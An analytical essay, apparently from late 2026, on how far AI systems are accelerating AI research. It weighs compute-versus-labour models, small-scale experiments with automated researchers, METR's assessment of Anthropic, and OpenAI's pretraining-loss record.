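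Much of the disagreement is therefore about the value of a. Whitfill and Wu's version with frontier-sized experiments amounts to a = 0, because a better algorithm improves the full training run and the experiment equally, so the number of such experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. The growth rates of training runs and chips support the claim that the number has fallen. It is less certain that this didn't slow progress, since hiring increased at the same time and may have made up for the missing experiments, and since some algorithmic progress seems to depend on growing training runs. Still, it's difficult to see how a could be zero if researchers learn anything from small models. The value of a presumably falls as algorithms approach the limits of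 what a chip can do.

### A threshold of 15%, and an estimate of 9%

Cunningham and colleagues avoid σ by asking how much more research gets done when AI becomes slightly more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration follows from two other numbers:

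- Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research effort also roughly tripled. A given proportional increase in effort has therefore bought an equal one in efficiency.
- A threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. This comes from the historical relationship between models' scores and their training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms and more compute raise the score in the same way.

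AI can keep up the pace without extra staff or chips if those 7 points triple research effort. Each point would then raise it by about 15% (or 17% with compounding).

To estimate the actual effect, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, whereas Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

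Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and small changes to it matter a lot. One of the studies they list estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting improvements after the main training phase. At that rate, the threshold drops to about 7% and the loop is already self-sustaining. If research effort has instead been growing fourfold a year, which Anthropic's compute spending makes plausible for at least one company, the threshold rises to 19%. The assumption of a steady pace is also getting harder to defend. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown a hundredfold in six months.

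The 9% is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2–4% per point. Faster engineers also don't speed up the experiments. If labour is a third of research costs and the inputs combine in a Cobb-Douglas production function, even a real fourfold gain in engineers' productivity would raise research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

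But the effect of the latest points could differ greatly from the average over all 16. If the first ten points had made no difference to engineers and the last six had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent effect would be about 25% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over 2025 and early 2026 as a whole, but poor evidence about whether it is self-sustaining now.

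One suggested alternative to surveys assumes that companies spend their money sensibly. In that case, the effect of one more point equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of how well capability replaces quantity. Older estimates put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3, so AI researchers would have to take up at least half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold.

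No company publishes the share of its research compute that coding agents use. A hundredfold rise in this share at OpenAI means that it was at most 1% at the start of 2026, since no share can exceed 100%. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, even a 1% share would pass 50% in under six months, so the share is probably the most useful single figure that AI companies could disclose.

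### Whether training data will run out

Data is missing from all of these estimates. Forecasters in the early 2020s expected the largest training runs to use up the public stock of human-written text somewhere between the middle of the decade and the early 2030s. They reasoned from a standard rule for efficient training, that a model's size and the amount of text it learns from should grow in proportion. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the need for text grows by the square root of five, or about 2.2 times a year, and the amount people write doesn't grow that fast. At that rate, a stock ten times as large as the biggest training set would last less than three years.

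Such forecasts depend heavily on whether algorithmic progress saves data as well as compute. Suppose again that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If the efficiency gains come entirely from getting more out of each word, the need for text grows only 1.3-fold a year, and the same tenfold reserve lasts nine years. If they come entirely from getting more out of each unit of model size, the need grows 3.9-fold a year, and the reserve runs out in under two years. Anson Ho and co-authors found that progress has mostly saved data, which points towards the longer estimate.

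Companies also no longer rely only on existing text. They filter it more carefully, pay specialist firms for expert-written examples, and build environments in which models practise tasks and get automatic feedback. They also use models to generate training data, which Denain and Wu count as a use of research compute, so a shortage of text becomes partly a shortage of compute.

A company behind the frontier can also train on the output of a stronger model, an option the leading company doesn't have. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

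If Beren Millidge is right that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, the 15% threshold is too low. Cunningham and colleagues count staff and compute as research effort but leave out companies' spending on data, for which hardly any estimates exist. If better data accounted for half of the yearly gain in efficiency (in logarithmic terms), research as they measure it would have produced only the other half. Each point of capability would then have to raise research effort by about 31% for AI to keep up the pace without continual increases in data spending.

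AI systems could lower that requirement by producing the data themselves. This is easiest where a computer can check the result, as with a proof or a program, because a model can then generate many attempts and keep the correct ones. It's much harder for work such as managing a clinical trial, where it can take years to find out whether a decision was right, and more compute doesn't shorten the wait.

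## Controlled experiments with automated researchers and small-scale tests

Estimates of σ from company spending disagree partly because hiring, chip prices and beliefs about large models all changed at once. An experiment can hold compute fixed and change one thing, such as the training method or who decides what to try. But most published experiments use models far smaller than the ones companies sell, so their usefulness depends on whether the findings carry over to larger models.

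### Whether small tests predict large ones

Anson Ho and co-authors estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They took a small modern language model, replaced its parts with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. The parts included the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model after each batch of text), the normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range) and the method for tracking word order.

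Most of these inventions saved less than a factor of two, and together they saved a factor of 7.9. That total includes the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the type used in today's language models. Multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7, so the savings partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for better data and other things the experiments left out brings the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

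To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network; GPT-3 had 175 billion). The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target for predicting text and 29 times less to reach a harder one. A Transformer with older parts stayed about equally far behind the modern one at every size.

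The other invention whose value grows with scale is a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and co-authors at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Two years later Hoffmann and co-authors at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow in proportion. The two rules perform similarly at the sizes Kaplan's team tested but diverge at larger ones, and later researchers traced the Kaplan team's mistake partly to the small scale of its tests.

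Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the switch to Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the better division of compute by 3.7, and everything else by about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Gundlach and colleagues find that these two still account for most of the gains if the measured difference between the LSTM and Transformer trends is off by 25% in either direction. Even so, the trend lines start at about a millionth of the compute they are extended to, which is a long way to extrapolate from such small models.

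There is also some evidence of fast progress at a fixed, modest scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs does not explain the reduction. Better data may explain much of it, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

Suppose a laboratory compares two new methods on a small model. Method A halves the compute needed at any scale. Method B needs 25% more compute than the current method, but its efficiency relative to that method doubles with each tenfold increase in scale. In a training run a thousand times larger, B would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 6.4 and A by a factor of 2, but a laboratory that tested both only at the small size would have rejected B. If most good ideas are like A, automated researchers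 can do nearly all their work on small models, and every efficiency gain lets them run more useful experiments on the same chips. If the important ideas are like B, the number of large experiments they can run limits progress, as in the version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate that counts frontier-sized experiments.

A compromise between these extremes is to test methods at several small sizes and compare the trends. Gundlach and colleagues discovered the Transformer's growing advantage this way, using only tiny models. A laboratory that tested A and B at two sizes a factor of ten apart would see B go from 25% worse than A to 60% better, and could guess that B's lead would keep growing at larger sizes. This uses about ten times as much compute as a single small test, but a hundredth as much as a full-sized one. It would still miss a method that helps only above a certain size.

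### What AI researchers achieve on a fixed budget

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a problem on which ideas could be tested quickly and with little compute. For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering the user and making things up, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce it in a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one Nvidia H200 chip. The agents shared their results on a forum and worked for up to 48 hours. Each method was scored on how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed on several benchmarks, and was disqualified if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

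The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains also persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is mildly encouraging for small-scale tests, but the increase in size is very small compared with the range Gundlach and colleagues considered.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the agents could learn from each attempt, while the researchers submitted an idea without seeing any results. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150, which inflates it because some scores are high by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

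The more informative comparison is between 30 runs in which agents started from a human researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so good starting ideas were apparently not scarce on these problems. The agents did not need much variety either. Across all ten problems, scores kept rising while the range of ideas stayed flat or narrowed slightly. For sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief), 98% of the agents' methods were versions of the same approach.

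The agents could run many cheap tests. About 150 attempts per problem come to roughly 75 chip-hours of training. Chen and colleagues put the cost of each agent at $4 an hour, so five agents working for two days cost $960, less than the $1,200 they would pay one person for eight hours. If the behaviour appeared only during long tasks and each test took a week, the same 150 attempts on five chips would take 30 weeks, however fast the agents thought. Chen and colleagues expect such problems to slow automated safety research, and suggest training models to predict which experiments are worth running.

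### How far better choices replace compute

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measures how much compute good experimental judgement saves. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results but writes no code. A second AI system, the same in every run, carries out the experiments. Each attempt at one of the eight research problems, such as choosing training data, gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same rules, and their best attempt set the standard.

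If a model needs 20 hours to match a score that took the best expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

Another measure in the same study seems to give weaker support than these figures do to the view that thought can replace experiments. The leading models' final scores after the full 40 hours, relative to the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models keep improving for longer, with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs still getting better after 30 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. But their final results have grown much more slowly than their savings in compute. One possible explanation is that each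 further improvement takes more compute than the last, so even a large saving leads to only a somewhat better result. Better choices would then help a company more if it wanted to match a known result with less compute than if it wanted to get as far as possible with its chips.

Jaffe and Sherburn also varied the amount of thinking while holding experiments constant. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring σ by experiment. They took Claude Opus 5.0, already at its highest reasoning setting, and made it keep thinking while its experiments ran. It wrote down predictions more often and read more of the literature. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the 95% range runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect.

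If the 1.38 figure is right, the extra thinking cost more than it saved at this scale. Judging by the reported costs, it came to around $140 per attempt, while 38% more time on the chip would have cost about $40. But the cost of thinking about an experiment doesn't grow much with the experiment's size. If the same thinking saved as large a share of a million-dollar experiment, it would save many times what it cost. A company with very expensive experiments therefore has more reason to use AI this way than an academic with one chip, provided the AI's judgement is as good at that scale.

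The problems were also unusually convenient, because the models could check their progress at any time against a score that closely tracked the final one. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, but it is large, and real research seldom comes with a reliable score. They also note that their budget is serial, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on one chip. This is different from needing half as many chips, because experiments run at the same time can't build on each other's results.

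If a model can predict an experiment's result, the experiment doesn't need to be run. When models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the study, the best models' error was about halfway between that of a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the minimum error set by variation between repeated runs. That minimum is at least a third of the naive error, so some experiments would still be needed even if the models' judgement were perfect.

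None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, and neither did another 1,600 or so experiments from the most successful runs. Most of the better ones combined published techniques. The human experts didn't invent anything either. 92% of their submissions tuned or combined existing methods, and the rest modified one, so the lack of new components doesn't necessarily mean that AI lacks originality. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough to make invention worthwhile.

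### Judging ideas before anyone tests them

A researcher who can test ideas quickly can be wrong often and still make progress. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models choose between proposals for AI safety research without running any experiments. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, all written by an AI model, and a model scores a point for picking the one that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for the researchers. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, and most scores were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

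The human figure depends on discussion and on which judgements were counted. Before they discussed the proposals, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after pairs of researchers had talked and Baig and colleagues had kept only strongly held judgements, and to 77% once they dropped the close calls. The models had no such discussion. In the online debate about *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. A commenter calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

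Nobody carried out the proposals, so the answers counted as correct are opinions. A model could lose points for being right about an idea that researchers underrate. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives AI agents the literature of four computing fields up to 2025 and compares their proposals with papers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents were better at identifying the directions a field would take than at choosing the concrete approaches. This comparison has a similar limitation, because what a field publishes depends on fashion and funding as well as merit. And in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, ideas from experienced researchers gave the agents no advantage.

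The low agreement among human experts probably matters more than the gap between people and models. If experts can hardly agree on which of two proposals is better, having many AI-written proposals is of little use until somebody tests them.

### Programmers who felt faster

All of these experiments replace the researcher, whereas METR's trials measured how much AI helps people who stay in charge. In 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects and had them list 246 tasks they planned to do anyway. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The tasks took them 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

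Those tools are long out of date, but the gap between believed and measured speed is still useful. A programmer who thinks a task took 80% of the usual time when it took 119% has overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the Anthropic staff who reported being four times as productive overestimated by the same factor, they were really 2.7 times as productive. The effect of each point of AI capability would then be about 6% instead of 9%, further below the 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The error need not be the same size, though, since people may judge a fourfold gain more accurately than a small loss.

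METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models seemed to make programmers materially faster. It describes the size of the effect as unreliable, because some programmers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, rather than risk having to work without AI. For example, if AI cut half of all tasks from ten hours to two and the other half from ten to nine, the true saving would be 45%. If programmers withheld the first kind of task, the trial would find a saving of only 10%.

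Many programmers had also begun to run several AI agents at once. A task that takes three hours instead of two looks like a slowdown, even if the programmer finished three other tasks in the meantime. METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than the one in the raw data. A year earlier, in 2025, the programmers had overestimated the benefit of AI.

Neither trial measures the speed of research. If a researcher writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day and then waits a week for a chip, a trial like METR's records only the hour spent coding.

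### Varying the compute

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called for experiments to test whether compute limits research, for instance by randomly varying how much compute researchers get. Reducing researchers' compute would be more practical than increasing it, and would put them in the position that automation is expected to create, where they can do plenty of thinking but run few experiments.

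How much to take away matters a great deal. With the equal-weights formula from the growth models, and the amount of thinking held constant, research effort would fall to these shares of its original level:

| σ | Half the compute | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 2% |
| 1 | 71% | 32% | 10% |
| 2 | 73% | 43% | 30% |

A trial that halved some teams' compute would almost certainly not distinguish these cases. It would mainly measure the weight of compute in research, which we also need to know. Only a much deeper cut would reveal σ, and few companies would limit their staff's compute that severely for long enough to learn anything.

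The experiment would be cheap to run with AI researchers instead of staff. Testing three levels of compute on eight problems, with six attempts at each combination, would take 144 runs and cost about $40,000 at the price per run that Jaffe and Sherburn paid for their best model. Converting scores into research effort would be harder, because the second half of an improvement may take far more work than the first. One could avoid this problem by measuring how much extra thinking makes up for a given cut in compute.

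A trial with human teams would also have to stop the teams given less compute from learning what the others found. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where their agents shared results, the agents closed 17% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 23%, though this was tried only once. In a company where teams talk to each other, a team with a hundredth of the compute could do quite well by copying, which would make compute look less important than it is.

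## Measurements of research speed inside AI companies

Without such trials, the best evidence at full scale comes from AI companies' own records. These cover the largest models and the most capable AI researchers, which outside experiments don't. But staff, chips and AI help all grow at once inside a company, so it is much easier to tell that research has sped up than why. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all published evidence on this in the autumn of 2026, and their findings differ a good deal.

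### From more code to more research

Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its software. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in the years before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code rather than measuring their value.

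In a personal note for METR, Kwa (2026) still concludes from the figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Every economic model Kwa tried gave this result. In a simple Cobb-Douglas model where research output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output, even if nothing else improves. If code counts for only a third, output doubles, and if half of the lines are also padding, the gain drops to 1.6 times.

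Doubling what researchers get done doesn't double the speed of AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work, and researchers also need compute for their experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

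Some of Anthropic's internal tests show much larger gains. In one, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But a computer can check such a result almost immediately, and the cost of Anthropic's training runs didn't fall by a factor of 52.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

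METR tried to measure progress at Anthropic directly. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

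The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

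Part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single large jump at Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits them quite well. A jump could come from one unusually large model, whereas a lasting change in slope is more likely to reflect faster research.

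When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understates how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

There is a third possibility, which I find harder to dismiss than the other two.

 

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of pseudonymous posts begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's scores had a very similar break in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score of any developer rose about 90% faster. Anthropic's models showed no such break at the time. If large-scale training by trial and error doubles a company's pace once, Anthropic may simply have doubled its pace a year and a half after OpenAI did. This would also explain the lower figure for all developers, since a company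 catching up improves faster than the frontier does.

Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents were not good enough yet. METR nevertheless guesses that AI causes most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR considers this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. Its reasons for crediting AI are among the parts Anthropic redacted.

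METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rough arithmetic supports this. If training compute grows fivefold a year and accounts for half of all progress, it would have to grow 125-fold a year to double the rate of progress by itself, which no company could afford.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is weaker evidence against a compute bottleneck than it sounds, because research can accelerate even while every team is short of chips, if Anthropic keeps buying them fast enough. People are also still needed. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

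Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and might help competitors move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that bear on which input is scarce. METR notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

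Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

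The factor of two matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

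### Google's different conclusion

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also finds that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

The weak-link models predict this combination when the automated components are a small part of the process. If AI did a fifth of the work instantly and the other steps took as long as before, the process would be only 1.25 times as fast. But people remain involved at Anthropic too, so their involvement alone can't explain the difference between the companies.

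One explanation is that Google's AI was less useful for research. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind had a much smaller speed-up than its competitors, because its models were substantially worse at coding and AI research and its staff probably made less use of them. The essay says this may not hold if most of the staff were using Anthropic's models.

The two findings may also be closer than they look. An acceleration of 1.2 or 1.3 could seem insignificant to one assessor and important to another, and METR's lowest estimate across different choices of analysis is 1.1. Google was also assessing itself, whereas METR was an outside assessor, though its access depended on the company it was assessing.

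### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss on a fixed sample of its own code. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki argues that progress on this measure is key to understanding progress in AI generally.

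GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain about the next piece of code as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 options for a model at 0.76.

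*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years. Standard scaling laws predict a gradual slowdown instead, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

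The factor of seven depends heavily on how slow the first period was, so the later pace need not be unusually fast. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, equal to three and a half years of progress at the first line's rate. But Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2, released nearly three years after GPT-4, was little better on this measure, and that the steep fall began with GPT-5.3.

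To explain the pause, the anonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company applied a backlog of ordinary human research, then did a few larger training runs on chips it had been unable to use well. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR's analysis for leaving it out.

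Two details fit this explanation. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, has about the same loss as GPT-5.5, so OpenAI could reach that level a year earlier by using a bigger model. And if loss fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in the autumn of 2026, it fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, less than twice the rate of the first line. On gw's account, the fall in loss should slow markedly in 2027 as the backlog runs out. If AI researchers are the cause, the fall should continue or steepen. Pachocki leans towards the second forecast, and thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

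In gw's story, OpenAI had more compute before 2026 than its pretraining methods could use, and it lacked a method that worked. That is closer to a shortage of ideas, or at least of engineering, than of compute, although the loss would look the same if new chips had arrived in February.

The measurement may also be misleading. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, which divides text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that such problems explain the break. That seems right for the tokenizer at least, since it changed roughly two years before the break.

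Better data could also lower the loss, without more compute or better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of yearly training recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. They measured scores on easy benchmarks rather than loss, and used far less compute than a company would. Still, a company that spent heavily on data in 2026 could show the same acceleration as one whose AI researchers had improved the algorithms.

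Pretraining loss also doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from feedback. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. At 7 points for each threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, that 22-point difference equals a gain of about thirtyfold. OpenAI therefore kept making progress overall during its long pause in pretraining. Its research may have moved to the stage where an extra chip or researcher achieved more.

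Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes a curve showing that the company's pretraining loss has also fallen over time. The levels are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because loss depends on the test text and on how each company splits it into tokens. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but sees drawbacks in using it to limit AI development. Under such a limit, companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, which is possible only if research can continue without ever larger pretraining runs.

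### Why faster progress does not identify the scarce input

Cotra uses METR's estimate to infer how much AI must be helping researchers. If training compute grew at its usual rate, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the overall factor of two, perhaps by 2.5 to 3. Algorithmic progress also depends on experiments, so researchers' own work must have sped up even more. In a Cobb-Douglas model that weights research labor and experimental compute equally, and keeps experimental compute on its old trend, the required increase in labor is the square of the acceleration in algorithmic progress, or about 6 to 9 times. Cotra widens this range to between 4 and 9 because it is uncertain how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

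The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, and on the growth of Anthropic's experimental compute, which the company has not published. The table uses the equal-weights formula to show how far cognitive labour must have risen above its old trend for algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast as before.

| σ | Experimental compute on its old trend | Experimental compute at twice its old trend |
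|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible | 3.3 |
| 0.71 | 11 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

If experimental compute stayed on trend, METR's finding would be strong evidence about σ. With σ at 0.5, no increase in labour could have produced the acceleration, because extra labour could at most double research effort. But if experimental compute was twice its old trend, labour must have roughly tripled whatever σ is, so the finding would be consistent with every value of σ in the table.

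However, the rows show that a company with the same staff, chips and rate of progress could be short of either compute or ideas, depending on σ. With compute at twice its trend and σ = 0.5, 10% more chips would raise research effort by 6.0%, while 10% more thinking would raise it by only 3.5%. With σ = 2, the increases would be 4.4% from the chips and 5.5% from the thinking.

There are reasons to think experimental compute did grow faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. This is compatible with METR's confidence about training compute, since the chips that train the final model are only part of the total. Using a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for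 less than 50% of the acceleration, compared with METR's 80%.

Suppose labour and experimental compute are both at 2.5 times their old trend, and progress is therefore 2.5 times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made progress 1.66 times as fast, which is 44% of the gain. The extra compute alone would have produced 34% of the gain. The remaining 22% appears only when both increase, so there is no uniquely correct way to divide the gain between labour and compute.

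METR and Tadepalli may therefore both be right. AI is responsible for most of the acceleration if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, since it would have bought fewer without AI. But more than half of the gain in this example would have disappeared if a regulator had kept the chips from Anthropic. Tadepalli sees this as a reason to favour regulation that restricts compute for research.

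Because ideas are getting harder to find, labour alone is a less plausible explanation for the acceleration. Cotra raises the required speed-up of researchers to about tenfold for this reason, which is close to what Anthropic's staff report, but the correction could be much larger. In the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year. For efficiency to grow 2.5 times as fast in logarithmic terms, effort would have to grow almost 16-fold a year and be 5.7 times its old trend after six months. With compute on trend and σ = 1, reaching that level would take 32 times the labour. Either ideas aren't getting harder to find that quickly, or some of the acceleration came from more compute, better data or a one-time gain from reinforcement learning.

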